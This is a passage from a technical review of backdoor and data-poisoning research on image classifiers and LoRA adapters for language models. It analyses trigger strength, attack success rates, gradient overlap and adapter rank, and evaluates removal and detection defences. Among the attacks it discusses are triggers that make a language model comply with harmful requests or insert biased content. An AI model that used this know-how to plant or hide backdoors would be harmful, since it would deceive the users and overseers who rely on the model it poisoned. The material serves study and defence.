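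Their exact formulas show how such a detector can have little effect on clean inputs. With S = 1.5, T = 1, π = 0.01 and α = 6, the linear part gives an output of +0.69 at the centre of the positive class. For a clean input, the squared term contributes about −0.03 on average, because noise moves the input slightly along q, and the constant b cancels most of that. For a triggered input, the squared term contributes −1.13, and the total is −0.49. The trigger moves the input about six times as far along q as typical noise does, so the squared term is about 36 times as large.

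Clean accuracy changes only at order π², so when π is small, halving it cuts the change to about a quarter. The poison shifts the decision boundary by an amount proportional to π, which lowers accuracy on one class and raises it on the other, but these changes cancel in the average at first order. Seddik and Seddik conclude that the attack leaves no first-order signature for a defender to detect. That is true of overall accuracy, but a defender who measured each class separately could in principle detect a first-order change. It would be hard to notice, since at π = 0.01 it is a fraction of a percentage point.

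The required trigger strength follows from two ways of detecting the trigger:

- A purely linear model has only w. Its weight along the trigger is proportional to πα, and a triggered input moves by α, so the push towards the attacker's label is proportional to πα². Keeping the push constant requires α ∝ π^(−1/2).
- With the squared term, β is proportional to πα² and multiplies another α², so the push is proportional to πα⁴. Keeping it constant requires only α ∝ π^(−1/4).

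An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against one that learns a feature for the trigger. For an ASR of 0.9, the full formulas are

α_linear = (1/T)·√(2k/π)

α_feature = (1/T)·(4k/π)^(1/4)

where k = κ/(1 − κ) and κ = S·(S + 1.28)/(1 + 2S²). With S = 1.5, κ is 0.76 and k is about 3.1. For T = 1 and π = 0.01, the required strength is about 25 for the linear model and 6 with feature learning.

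These formulas hold in the limit of very small π. At π = 0.01, the exact solution with α = 6 gives an ASR of only about 80%, and reaching 90% takes a strength of nearly 8. The linear model still needs a strength of about 25. In this example, feature learning therefore reduces the required trigger strength by a factor of about three, rather than four. Neither model can reach an ASR of 100%, however strong the trigger. With S = 1.5, the limit is about 98.5%.

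The triggers that need the least strength are those along directions in which the clean data vary little, and these should also disturb the clean task least. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, where T is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), v is the trigger direction and Σ describes how much the data vary in each direction. T is therefore large when the data vary little along v. If the clean data have a standard deviation of 0.1 along v, T is 10 and the required strengths fall from 25 and 6 to 2.5 and 0.6. One sentence in the paper mistakenly describes T as large when the trigger points along directions in which the data already vary, which is the opposite of what follows from the formula.

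Seddik and Seddik tested the predictions on Gaussian data fitted to sets of images. For handwritten digits with π = 0.01 and α = 1, the ASR was 97% with the squared term and 15% without it. Clean accuracy was also higher with the squared term (97% versus 85%), although it should be the same for both models under the theory, so something other than the trigger detector must have contributed to the gap. They also found that a neural network needed a weaker trigger when its features could change during training than when they were nearly fixed.

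Much of the separation follows from the model's assumptions. The clean task is linear, so only the backdoor needs the squared term, and setting β to zero would remove most of the backdoor with almost no effect on the clean task. If the clean task needed the same squared term, the choice of direction q would have to trade off one task against the other. Seddik and Seddik also fix q in their main analysis. When they trained it with the other parameters, its overlap with the trigger reached between 64% and 95% of the maximum possible.

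They present the result as an explanation for Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model barely depends on the size of its training set. The explanation is only partial, because under the π^(−1/4) rule a twentyfold drop in the poisoned share still requires a trigger about twice as strong. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it has no term for the number of poisoned examples.

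### A direction that clean data never use

The extreme case of an easily learned trigger is one that changes the input in a direction along which clean data don't vary, such as by lightening a pixel that is black in every clean image. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a linear model can then learn a backdoor from a single poisoned example without changing its behaviour on clean data.

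The model's weights can be written as w = w₀ + s·e, where e is the unused direction and w₀ is perpendicular to it. Clean inputs have no component along e, so only w₀ affects them, while the poisoned example lies entirely along e, so only s affects it. The usual penalty on large weights also splits, because ‖w‖² = ‖w₀‖² + s² by Pythagoras' theorem. Training therefore solves two independent problems, and the solution for w₀ is the same as it would have been without the poisoned example. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding an always-zero column to real datasets. On 100 random test inputs, the clean and poisoned models' predictions matched to two decimal places.

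This is the toy adapter with c = 0, and it is the only result here in which the separation is exact. It agrees with an earlier theorem by Wang and colleagues that, for normally distributed data, the best trigger lies along the direction of smallest variance.

Peinemann and colleagues extend the attack to networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They show that the backdoor succeeds but not that clean predictions stay the same, and they assume very wide layers whose weights stay close to their random starting values. In their experiments, one poisoned example was enough to backdoor such networks completely, sometimes with a modest loss of clean accuracy. On the small colour images of CIFAR-10, the trigger added at test time was not subtle, with a norm about four times that of the largest clean image.

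### Orthogonality in full-size networks

Zhang and colleagues, whose gradient angle the previous section described, try to extend this kind of explanation to ordinary deep networks. They start with the order in which a network learns the two behaviours. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and tracked 13 attacks. By epoch 10, the ASR was at least 93% for every attack, while clean accuracy was between 68% and 82%. Clean accuracy rose to between 90% and 94% by epoch 100.

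Zhang and colleagues describe this as two phases, a rapid one for the backdoor and a gradual one for the clean task. The phases overlap a good deal, since these networks had already learned most of the clean task by epoch 10. The backdoor came first most clearly in a network with a different activation function, Softplus. At epoch 10, its attack success rate was 99% but its clean accuracy was only 22%, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes.

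Their argument for why the backdoor then persists has three premises:

1. Training happens in two stages. The network first reaches weights θ_b that contain the backdoor, and then moves to θ_c by learning the clean task.
2. During the second stage, outputs change in proportion to the change in the weights: f(x, θ_c) = f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights.
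3. For every triggered training input x_b, that gradient is perpendicular to the move, so ∇f(x_b, θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b) = 0.

Substituting the third premise into the second gives f(x_b, θ_c) = f(x_b, θ_b), so learning the clean task doesn't change the output on triggered inputs. Zhang and colleagues present this as a theorem. It is valid, but it follows almost directly from the premises, which already assume that clean training moves the weights only in directions that don't affect triggered inputs. The theorem's value therefore depends on whether the premises are true.

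To test the first premise, they compared ordinary poisoned training with training in sequence. They trained a network for 10 epochs on the poisoned dataset, then for 100 epochs on clean images alone. The attack success rate was still 100% after the second stage, and clean accuracy was 91%, against 94% for ordinary poisoned training. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the backdoor persists, because in the other runs the poisoned images stayed in the training data throughout and kept reinforcing it. The test covers only one attack, BadNets, which uses a small fixed patch as its trigger. The first stage also included ordinary images, so the network had learned much of the clean task before the second stage began.

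The second premise is the linear approximation discussed under task arithmetic in the previous section. It works best when training barely changes the weights, which is doubtful for a network with 90 epochs of training left.

The gradient angles measured by Zhang and colleagues support the third premise. For BadNets, the angle was 72° at epoch 10 and 79° at epoch 100, which correspond to cosines of 0.30 and 0.19. This overlap is small, but it is far larger than the cosine of about 0.0003 that two randomly chosen directions would typically have in a network with ten million weights. Since the angles are below 90°, a small step on the clean task should slightly reinforce the backdoor.

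The measurement also differs from the quantity in the premise, which concerns each triggered input separately and the weights' entire movement during the second stage. The angle between two average gradients at a single moment can be close to 90° even if the angles for many individual inputs are far from it.

A second theorem drops exact orthogonality. It bounds the later error on triggered inputs by

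later backdoor error ≤ 2·(earlier backdoor error) + 2·(average squared change in output on triggered inputs)

where the change is the one that clean training causes. Zhang and colleagues then bound this change by a measure of gradient overlap. Small overlap therefore means that the backdoor survives, provided that the other factors in the bound are moderate. They also infer the converse, that large overlap leads to a large backdoor error, but an upper bound can't show that. The derivation has another problem. It requires at least as many clean examples as weights, while the analysis as a whole assumes a network with more weights than examples.

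### Attacks that break the pattern

Zhang and colleagues claim that defences work well against attacks with nearly perpendicular gradients and badly against the rest. They tested 14 attacks and 12 defences. Four of the defences try to remove the backdoor from a trained model. Fine-pruning and ANP delete or suppress neurons, while NAD and SEAM retrain the network to make it forget the trigger. The table gives the ASR that remained after each of these four defences, for six of the attacks on CIFAR-10.

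| Attack | Final angle | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP | SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 79° | 2% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Lira | 73° | 60% | 100% | 22% | 2% |
| SIG | 72° | 79% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Instagram | 62° | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Reflection | 61° | 100% | 99% | 94% | 27% |
| Composite | 43° | 91% | 94% | 95% | 52% |

BadNets, Reflection and Composite fit the claim. Composite, which uses a combination of ordinary image features as its trigger, has the most gradient overlap, and none of the four methods came close to removing it. The other attacks fit poorly. Instagram, which applies a photo filter to the whole image, has almost the same angle as Reflection, yet every method removed Instagram. Lira and SIG have angles above 70° but kept most or nearly all of their strength against two of the methods. On a second dataset, of traffic signs, the same methods removed Lira easily, while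 Fine-pruning and NAD left Instagram with an ASR above 70%. The angle helps predict whether a backdoor can be removed, but the attack, the defence and the dataset matter at least as much.

The results for detection are similar. Three methods that inspect a trained model missed both the Reflection and Composite backdoors on CIFAR-10. Four methods that look for poisoned inputs found none of the Reflection examples. Of these four, only Spectre found any Composite examples, and it caught 80% of them.

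Label-specific poisoning is a more controlled test, because it changes the backdoor's rule while keeping the trigger. The attacker makes the trigger work on only one class, for example by training the network to label images of class 3 as class 6 when the trigger is present. The network then has to detect both the trigger and class 3, and recognising class 3 is part of the clean task. For a patch trigger, the angle fell from 79° to between 47° and 50°.

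Removal became harder, but how much harder varied widely between pairs of classes. Fine-pruning and NAD had reduced the ASR of the ordinary patch backdoor to about 1%. For the backdoor from class 3 to class 6, they reduced it only to 50% and 43%, respectively. For two other pairs, the ASR after removal was between 7% and 12%, although the angles were nearly the same. To keep the trigger from affecting other classes, the researchers also trained on triggered images of those classes with correct labels. This extra training may have changed more than the overlap.

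The angle also fell when the attacker used training labels that gave the attacker's class low confidence. With these labels, the patch backdoor still had an ASR of 100%, but its angle was 66°, and its ASR fell to 14% after Fine-pruning and 18% after NAD. The poisoning rate had much less effect on the angle, which stayed between 78° and 80° for the patch trigger at rates from 1% to 50%.

Zhang and colleagues' other property, linearity, describes how the network computes the backdoor. They selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most on triggered inputs, added small random changes to the inputs of this subnetwork, and measured how well a straight line predicted the changes in its outputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the score was 0.99 for BadNets and 0.68 for Composite, compared with 0.47 for a model without a backdoor.

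This can probably be reconciled with Seddik and Seddik's detector, which has to be non-linear, because a ReLU neuron can behave in both ways. It can output zero on clean inputs, which keeps the detector inactive, and respond in proportion to its input once a strong trigger switches it on. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the high scores, but their proof that linearity makes a backdoor persist depends on the orthogonality result and its assumptions.

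### How much separation to expect

For a simple trigger and a network with plenty of capacity, these theories predict mostly separate directions inside shared weights. The toy adapter gives a rough idea of how separate they might be. In it, projecting out the trigger removes a fraction c² of the clean response, where c is also the magnitude of the cosine between the gradients. If the same relation held in real networks, removing the trigger would lose 4% to 9% of the clean response for BadNets, whose cosines are 0.19 to 0.30, and more than half for Composite, whose cosine is 0.73. The mismatches in the table are a reason to treat these figures with caution.

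Each theory also assumes spare capacity for the backdoor. Li and Liu's inputs have very many dimensions, Seddik and Seddik's neuron has an unused squared term, and Peinemann and colleagues' exact result needs a direction that clean data never use. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the network, the final angle for BadNets fell from 76° with eight convolutional layers to 69° with six and 60° with four. The prediction should therefore weaken as capacity becomes scarce.

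In Li and Liu's setting, training starts from small random weights, and only the size of its features can put one task ahead of the other. Fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained weights instead. The model already responds strongly to many features that the clean task needs, and perhaps hardly at all to a meaningless string like "cf". By the same reasoning about learning times, the clean task would have a head start, and the order seen in image classifiers might well reverse. A LoRA adapter also has much less capacity. At rank 8, the clean task and the backdoor have to share eight numbers in each adapted layer.

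## What a low-rank adapter adds

Eight numbers per layer seems very little for two behaviours, and people often explain entanglement in LoRA adapters by this lack of room. The argument has four steps:

1. At rank r, an adapter can change the output of a weight matrix in at most r independent directions.
2. The clean task needs k of those directions.
3. The trigger needs at least one more.
4. If r is smaller than k + 1, the two behaviours must therefore share directions or compete for them.

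The first step is correct for a single matrix, but an adapter usually covers many. Lelle's adapters change seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, so at rank 16 they have 196 × 16 = 3,136 directions. A backdoor that doesn't fit in one layer may fit in another. As for the second step, nobody knows k in advance for a real task. For Lelle's classifier, k was apparently at most eight per matrix, because clean accuracy was as high at rank 8 as at rank 32.

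The third step is often false, and the fourth conflates two different outcomes. If the behaviours compete and the adapter doesn't learn the backdoor, there is nothing to remove. If they share directions, the adapter contains both, and removing one may damage the other. A small linear model shows when each outcome occurs.

### A case with an exact solution

Take a single layer, and let M be the update that would serve both tasks perfectly. The adapter can only produce an update ΔW of rank r. Suppose that the loss is the squared error and that the inputs are whitened, which means rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction and without correlations. The average error is then

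E‖Mx − ΔW·x‖² = ‖M − ΔW‖²

where the right-hand side adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices. The best adapter is therefore the rank-r matrix closest to M.

The singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of terms σ·u·vᵀ. Each term responds to inputs along v and produces an output along u, with strength σ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. According to the Eckart–Young theorem, keeping only the r strongest terms gives the closest rank-r matrix. The squared error is the sum of the squared strengths of the omitted terms.

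Suppose that the clean task has strength 3 and the backdoor has strength 1, with perpendicular inputs and perpendicular outputs:

M = 3·u_c·v_cᵀ + 1·u_t·v_tᵀ

At rank 1, the best update is 3·u_c·v_cᵀ, which performs the clean task perfectly, omits the backdoor entirely and has an error of 1. Keeping the backdoor and dropping the clean task would give an error of 9. Blending the two evenly, with an input direction halfway between the two inputs and an output direction halfway between the two outputs, gives an error of at least 6. At rank 2, both behaviours fit in separate directions and the error is zero. In this example, then, too low a rank removes the backdoor rather than entangling it with the clean task.

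The normal task and the backdoor partly blend if their inputs overlap. With a cosine of 0.3 between v_c and v_t, the best rank-1 update still produces about 11% of the backdoor's intended output when the trigger appears.

The backdoor's strength depends on the poisoning rate, although the whitening hides this. Suppose the trigger adds one unit along v_t in a fraction ρ of the training examples and is uncorrelated with the clean features. The backdoor's strength after whitening is then √ρ times the change in output that the attacker wants. For a change of 2 and a poisoning rate of 4%, the strength is 0.4. If the clean task has four directions, with strengths of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the backdoor is the fourth strongest of the five directions. A rank-3 adapter leaves it out, a rank-4 adapter learns it but leaves out the weakest clean direction, and a rank-5 adapter learns all five. At a poisoning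 rate of 10%, the backdoor's strength is 0.63, so even the rank-3 adapter learns it, in place of the clean direction with strength 0.6.

The third step of the argument fails if both tasks produce the same output direction u:

M = 3·u·v_cᵀ + 1·u·v_tᵀ = u·(3·v_c + v_t)ᵀ

This matrix has rank 1, so one direction carries both behaviours exactly. This is common. In a classifier with two labels, only the difference between the two scores matters, which is why the one-output toy adapter from the discussion of entanglement could hold both behaviours. A backdoor that makes a language model comply with harmful requests may be similar, because normal training pushes the model towards refusing and the backdoor pushes it away.

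The two behaviours now share the adapter's only direction, but they can still be separated. As in the toy example, someone who knows v_t can subtract it from the input side, which leaves the clean response intact if v_c and v_t are perpendicular. If the tasks had the same input direction and different outputs, the update would still have rank 1, but the layer would respond identically to clean and triggered inputs. A backdoor therefore needs its own input direction somewhere in the model. This direction adds rank only if the output direction is also new.

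### Rank in trained adapters

A rank-16 adapter seems to have enough capacity for both a normal task and a backdoor. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples. On eight tests of common sense, clean accuracy averaged 87.4%, compared with 87.5% for adapters trained without the backdoor, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.7%. On medical exam questions, clean accuracy was 64.9% with the backdoor and 65.0% without it. Adapters that changed only two matrices in each layer, which are included in these averages, learned both behaviours as well as the others did.

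Programming was an exception. Accuracy on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, fell from 43.7% to 16.9%. Since the rank was the same for every task, this could mean programming needs more directions. But MBPP has fewer than a thousand problems, including those for testing, and each backdoor dataset had 500 examples. If the researchers mixed in a whole backdoor dataset, the backdoor would have had a very large weight in the combined loss, which could explain the drop even if the rank was high enough.

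Another of their comparisons also points to the training data. When they further trained a finished common-sense adapter on backdoor examples alone, accuracy averaged 41%, less than half of what joint training gave at the same rank. With some backdoors it fell almost to zero. The adapters clearly had enough capacity for both behaviours, but the second stage did not train them to preserve the first.

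Few studies vary the rank while training both behaviours together. Lelle did so with 25 poisoned examples:

| Rank | ASR | Clean accuracy | Multiplier α/r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% | 96.3% | 2 |
| 16 | 100% | 95.7% | 1 |
| 32 | 100% | 95.4% | 0.5 |

The three training runs at rank 8 gave similar results, from 51.7% to 55.0%. The rank-16 figure seems to come from a single run, but three runs at that rank with 24 poisoned examples averaged 94%. The effect is in the direction the linear model predicts, with too little rank harming the weaker behaviour but not the clean task. Using fewer poisoned examples had a similar effect, as the linear model also predicts. At rank 16, the ASR averaged 46% with 18 poisoned examples and 56% with 19, so halving the rank weakened the backdoor about as much as removing six or seven of the 25 examples.

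A shortage of directions is only one possible cause. Lelle kept α at 16, so the multiplier α/r changed along with the rank. Lelle also stopped all training after 200 steps, and a larger adapter might learn a rare pattern in fewer steps. Compared with clean adapters, poisoned ones had updates that grew most in the gate projection, one of the feed-forward matrices, by 4.6% at rank 8, 2.9% at rank 16 and 2.6% at rank 32. If the rank-8 adapters had left the backdoor out for lack of room, the poison should have changed them less than this. Training for longer at rank 8 would help show whether they lacked room or training steps.

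*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) reports the same pattern over a much wider range, from rank 4 to rank 512. As the rank rose, performance on clean data stayed stable and resistance to backdoors fell. The paper also compares LoRA with full fine-tuning theoretically, treating the network as infinitely wide and assuming the two methods differ in only one layer. It concludes that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning but is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker uses no trigger and corrupts training data only to make the model worse.

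The experimental results for untargeted poisoning also agree, since performance dropped sharply when the rank was below a threshold. Input directions can explain the contrast with backdoors. A trigger gives the false labels their own input direction, which a small adapter can ignore. Corrupted examples without a trigger look like ordinary ones, so a small adapter has to fit a compromise between right and wrong labels, whereas a large one can perhaps memorise the wrong ones individually. Low rank can therefore harm the clean task when no feature, such as a backdoor's trigger, distinguishes the bad data.

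A direct comparison of the two methods comes from Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They gave a 4-billion-parameter model the same backdoor twice, using a trigger that makes it comply with harmful requests:

| Training method | Complies with trigger | Complies without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 95% | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 73% | 5% |

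The LoRA backdoor is weaker and less specific to its trigger. A partial blend of the two behaviours would produce compliance without the trigger, so this is some evidence for the original claim. But the researchers followed a different published recipe for each method. They trained the LoRA model for five passes through the data and the other model for three, and used a learning rate twenty times higher for LoRA. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to rank.

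Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with refusals to all the harmful requests. They then took the strongest output directions of each model's weight change and translated them into words. For LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. One could therefore tell from the strongest directions that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but not that a trigger could switch it off. One possible explanation is that normal refusals and the backdoor use the same output direction.

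The input directions were equally ambiguous. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second among all words in how well it matched the inputs that the changed weights respond to. It ranked just as high in the controls, where it had no effect on the answers. A model without a backdoor can evidently learn to represent a trigger because the trigger appears in its training data.

The two tasks can also compete without a strict limit on rank. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that when models that control robots are trained on few poisoned examples, the much more frequent clean updates to shared parameters interfere with learning the backdoor.

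Luong and Chen also varied the rank, but in situation (b), where the backdoor is already in the base model and the adapter is meant to remove it. Their method, which is based on the idea that an update's strength matters more than its rank, worked across a broad range of ranks. This result is weak evidence about how much rank two behaviours need when they train together.

Overall, the evidence on joint training suggests that low rank makes a backdoor weaker. Attack success rates alone can't show whether it also makes the surviving backdoor harder to separate from the normal task. Testing that would require training adapters at several ranks until their backdoors were equally strong, then comparing how hard the backdoors are to remove.

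### Where in the adapter the backdoor sits

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. An adapter can change the attention part's query, key, value and output matrices, the feed-forward matrices, or all of them. If the adapter stored the backdoor in one part and the clean task in another, a defender could delete its changes to the first part and keep its changes to the second.

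Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, an early version of the *LoRATK* research, tested this on adapters that held both a mathematics task and a backdoor. One backdoor inserted the word "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI. The other made answers about Joe Biden negative, which the researchers measured with a score from 0 (negative) to 100 (positive). They deleted one part of the adapter at a time:

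| Part deleted | Answers with "Amazon" | Positivity score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 31.8 |
| Query | 95% | 32.6 |
| Key | 90% | 29.7 |
| Value | 75% | 63.3 |
| Output | 82.5% | 58.7 |
| Feed-forward | 35% | 68.7 |
| Adapter without a backdoor | 0% | 76.2 |

Deleting the feed-forward part of each adapter had the largest effect on both backdoors and did no visible harm to the clean task. The two adapters then scored 30.5% and 30.8% on a mathematics test, compared with 30.2% for an adapter that never had a backdoor. Liu and colleagues conclude that backdoors may separate naturally from the clean task.

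The results support a weaker conclusion. More than a third of the answers still contained "Amazon" after the feed-forward part was deleted, so the rest of the adapter held a working part of the backdoor. The base model alone scored 27.7% on the mathematics test, so the whole adapter added only about 2.5 percentage points, leaving little benefit for the deletion to remove. The feed-forward part also has about 58% of the adapter's parameters in this model if the adapter covers every matrix, so deleting it should have a larger effect than deleting any other part, even if the backdoor were spread evenly.

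For the Biden backdoor, the separation is less clear than the researchers suggest. Deleting the value matrices alone closed 71% of the gap to the clean adapter's score, deleting the output matrices closed 61%, and deleting the feed-forward part closed 83%, though the researchers describe the effect of deleting other parts as much smaller. These figures add up to 215%, so the parts can't each hold an independent share of the backdoor. It probably depends on several of them working together, so that deleting any one disrupts it.

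In the 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues found a sharper result for a different kind of adapter, which they trained on a backdoor alone. Deleting the adapter's feed-forward part reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%. The experiment shows where training puts a backdoor when the adapter learns nothing else, but it doesn't show whether a defender could separate a backdoor from a clean task.

Lelle's experiments on a jointly trained classifier also suggest that the response to the trigger depends on the feed-forward part. Lelle used activation patching, which replaces the signals in one part of a model while it processes an input, to measure how much the output depends on that part. Patching the last feed-forward matrix (the down projection) in the middle and later layers cut the response to the trigger from 73% to 3%. Patching the gate projection cut it to 10%, and patching the value matrices had no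 meaningful effect.

The gate projection was nevertheless the matrix whose update grew most when Lelle added poison, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. But it can help estimate how much a backdoor adds to an adapter. At rank 16, the gate projection's update grew by 2.9%. If the clean part of the update stayed the same and the backdoor's part were perpendicular to it, the backdoor's part would be about 24% as large as the clean part, by Pythagoras' theorem (√(1.029² − 1) ≈ 0.24). A backdoor with a 100% ASR can therefore be a fairly small addition to an adapter, although this calculation assumes the separation that a defender would want to establish.

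A backdoor does not need the feed-forward part. In the 2025 paper, the adapters that changed only two matrices per layer changed attention matrices, either query and key or query and value, and their ASR averaged at least 99.8%. Backdoors seem to be stored mostly in the feed-forward part when the adapter can change it, but a rule that always deletes that part would miss every backdoor in an adapter that changes only attention matrices.

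### Why A and B can mislead

It is tempting to look for the backdoor inside the adapter's two factors, since A and B are what the file contains. Each column of B belongs to one row of A, and at rank 8 there are only eight such pairs to inspect. But for any invertible r × r matrix Q,

BA = (BQ)(Q⁻¹A)

For any invertible matrix Q, the factors BQ and Q⁻¹A give the same update as B and A, so the model behaves identically with either pair. A single column of B or row of A therefore has no fixed meaning.

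The rank-2 solution from the worked case shows what this does to a search for the backdoor. In one version of the factors, the columns of B are 3·u_c and u_t, and the rows of A are v_c and v_t. The first pair is the clean task and the second is the backdoor, so deleting the second pair removes the backdoor at no cost. Now let Q be a rotation by 45°. The new pairs are

- column (3·u_c + u_t)/√2 with row (v_c + v_t)/√2
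- column (−3·u_c + u_t)/√2 with row (−v_c + v_t)/√2

Both pairs now respond to clean inputs and to the trigger. Deleting either pair halves both behaviours and makes clean inputs produce part of the backdoor's output. The product BA is the same as before, so a defender can still separate the two behaviours perfectly there, but they would look thoroughly entangled if overlap were measured pair by pair.

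This matters for studies that treat the r numbers in Ax as neurons. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls them "inline neurons" and ranks them by their influence on normal behaviour. Such a ranking can be useful for one adapter file, but it doesn't describe the stored behaviour, because a rotation would change the ranking without changing any of the model's answers. Comparing the third number in one adapter with the third in another is meaningless unless the adapters are linked, for example if one was the starting point for training the other.

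The singular value decomposition of the product avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on Q. It recovers the two behaviours in the worked case because their directions are perpendicular and their strengths differ. If both strengths were 1, the decomposition would not be unique, and the rotated pairs would be as valid as the originals. If the behaviours overlapped, the singular directions would mix them. So a singular direction that affects both behaviours, like a shared column of B, doesn't prove that they are inseparable.

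Even when two adapters have different products, the resulting models can behave identically. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward block, and the matrices before and after them to match, leaves every output unchanged. In a fully fine-tuned model, this reordering makes the weight change large in every direction and can hide the backdoor from methods that inspect weights. An adapter allows much less reordering, because swapping two units is a rank-1 change to each matrix and a rank-8 adapter has room for only a handful of swaps.

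### Adding two adapters

People often combine adapters to get several skills at once, and some removal methods add or subtract an update to cancel a backdoor. The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues combined a clean adapter with a backdoored one by adding the factors first and multiplying afterwards. In the notation used here, that gives

(B_c + B_t)(A_c + A_t) = B_c·A_c + B_t·A_t + B_c·A_t + B_t·A_c

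The first two terms are the original updates, and the last two are cross terms that neither adapter contained. B_t·A_c takes inputs that matter for the clean task and produces the backdoor's output, while B_c·A_t takes inputs that matter for the backdoor and produces the clean task's output.

With B_c = 3·u_c, A_c = v_cᵀ, B_t = u_t and A_t = v_tᵀ, the combined update is (3·u_c + u_t)(v_c + v_t)ᵀ. The two behaviours were separate before merging, but a clean input now produces the backdoor's output at full strength, and the trigger produces the same result as a clean input. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of factors. Flipping the signs of both B_t and A_t leaves the backdoor adapter unchanged but flips the sign of both cross terms in the combined update.

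The damage was much smaller in practice. After Liu and colleagues merged a backdoor adapter into a mathematics adapter this way, 90% of the relevant answers contained "Amazon", and accuracy on the mathematics test was 29.9%, compared with 30.2% for the clean adapter. Perhaps the cross terms of large adapters mostly produce outputs that don't affect later layers.

The 2025 paper used an exact alternative. It placed the columns of B_c and B_t side by side and stacked the rows of A_c on top of those of A_t, which gives B_c·A_c + B_t·A_t with no cross terms but raises the rank to as much as 2r. However, the adapters' behaviours don't add exactly even when their weights do. When the two adapters changed the same matrices, the merged versions had an average ASR of 55%, compared with 99.7% after joint training, and a clean accuracy of 86% on the common-sense tests. Since there were no cross terms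 to weaken the backdoor, the likely cause is that each adapter changes the signals that later layers receive, so the other adapter no longer gets the inputs it was trained on.

The order of operations matters even more for a defender who has an estimate of the backdoor's update and wants to subtract it. The correct result is BA − B_t·A_t. Subtracting the factors separately gives

(B − B_t)(A − A_t) = BA + B_t·A_t − B·A_t − B_t·A

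in which the backdoor's own term has a plus sign. If B and A contain the two behaviours as separate pairs and the estimate covers only the backdoor's pair, with zeros elsewhere, the last two terms cancel the backdoor and the result is correct. If the estimate comes from a separately trained adapter, its factors have no reason to match, and the subtraction can strengthen the backdoor it was supposed to remove.

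## What regularisation does to the overlap

Regularisation is anything in training that discourages complicated solutions. A limit on rank restricts how many directions an update can use, while regularisation more often restricts how large the weights can grow. Its most common form is weight decay, which adds (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss, so that large weights increase the loss more than small ones. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, whereas in the combined loss it was the weight given to the backdoor.

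Weight decay might push the normal task and the backdoor into more separate directions, suppress the backdoor while sparing the normal task, or shrink both by about the same amount. In a solvable model, the outcome depends largely on how much the clean data vary along the trigger direction.

### A penalised linear classifier

In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues analyse a linear classifier trained with weight decay. As in Seddik and Seddik's model, the clean data form two bell-shaped clouds, centred on μ and −μ. The attacker takes negative examples that make up a fraction ρ of the whole training set, moves each by α along a trigger direction v of length 1, and relabels it as positive.

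Two numbers describe the trained weights w. The benign alignment h_μ is the average of μ·w, the response to the clean signal. The trigger alignment h_v is the average of v·w, the response to one unit of the trigger. Suppose that μ and v are perpendicular, that noise along each is independent of noise in other directions, and that its variance is s_μ² along μ and s_v² along v. With m = ‖μ‖² and a squared-error loss, the alignments are

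h_μ = τm·[(1 − 2ρ)·b + τρ(1 − ρ)·α²] / D

h_v = τρα·[a + 2τ(1 − ρ)·m] / D

where

a = λ + τ·s_μ²

b = λ + τ·s_v²

D = (a + τm)·b + τρ·[a + τ(1 − ρ)·m]·α²

The factor τ corrects for limited data and approaches 1 when the examples far outnumber the input's dimensions. Apart from a small effect through τ, the weight decay penalty affects the alignments only through a and b, where it is added to the variance of the data. Weight decay therefore has the same effect on the alignments as adding equal noise in every direction.

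### What a stronger trigger does

Flynn and colleagues derive three results about the trigger. The first is that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger. At α = 0, the poisoned examples are negative examples with the wrong label, and they weaken the classifier's response to μ. As α grows, the classifier can fit the poisoned examples through v instead, so h_μ recovers.

A larger h_μ matters only when data is limited, because the weights then contain random errors, and increasing h_μ makes it larger relative to them. With unlimited data, a larger h_μ would make no difference, because doubling every weight leaves all the predicted labels unchanged. For two classes of CIFAR-10 images, the random errors account for about 20% of the variance in the classifier's output, compared with less than 0.5% for the trigger.

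The second result is that the attack success rate (ASR) peaks at a finite training trigger strength and then falls, if the test trigger stays the same size. In the formula, h_v has α in the numerator and α² in the denominator. When the training trigger is very strong, a small weight along v is enough to give the poisoned examples their false label, so a weaker test trigger has little effect.

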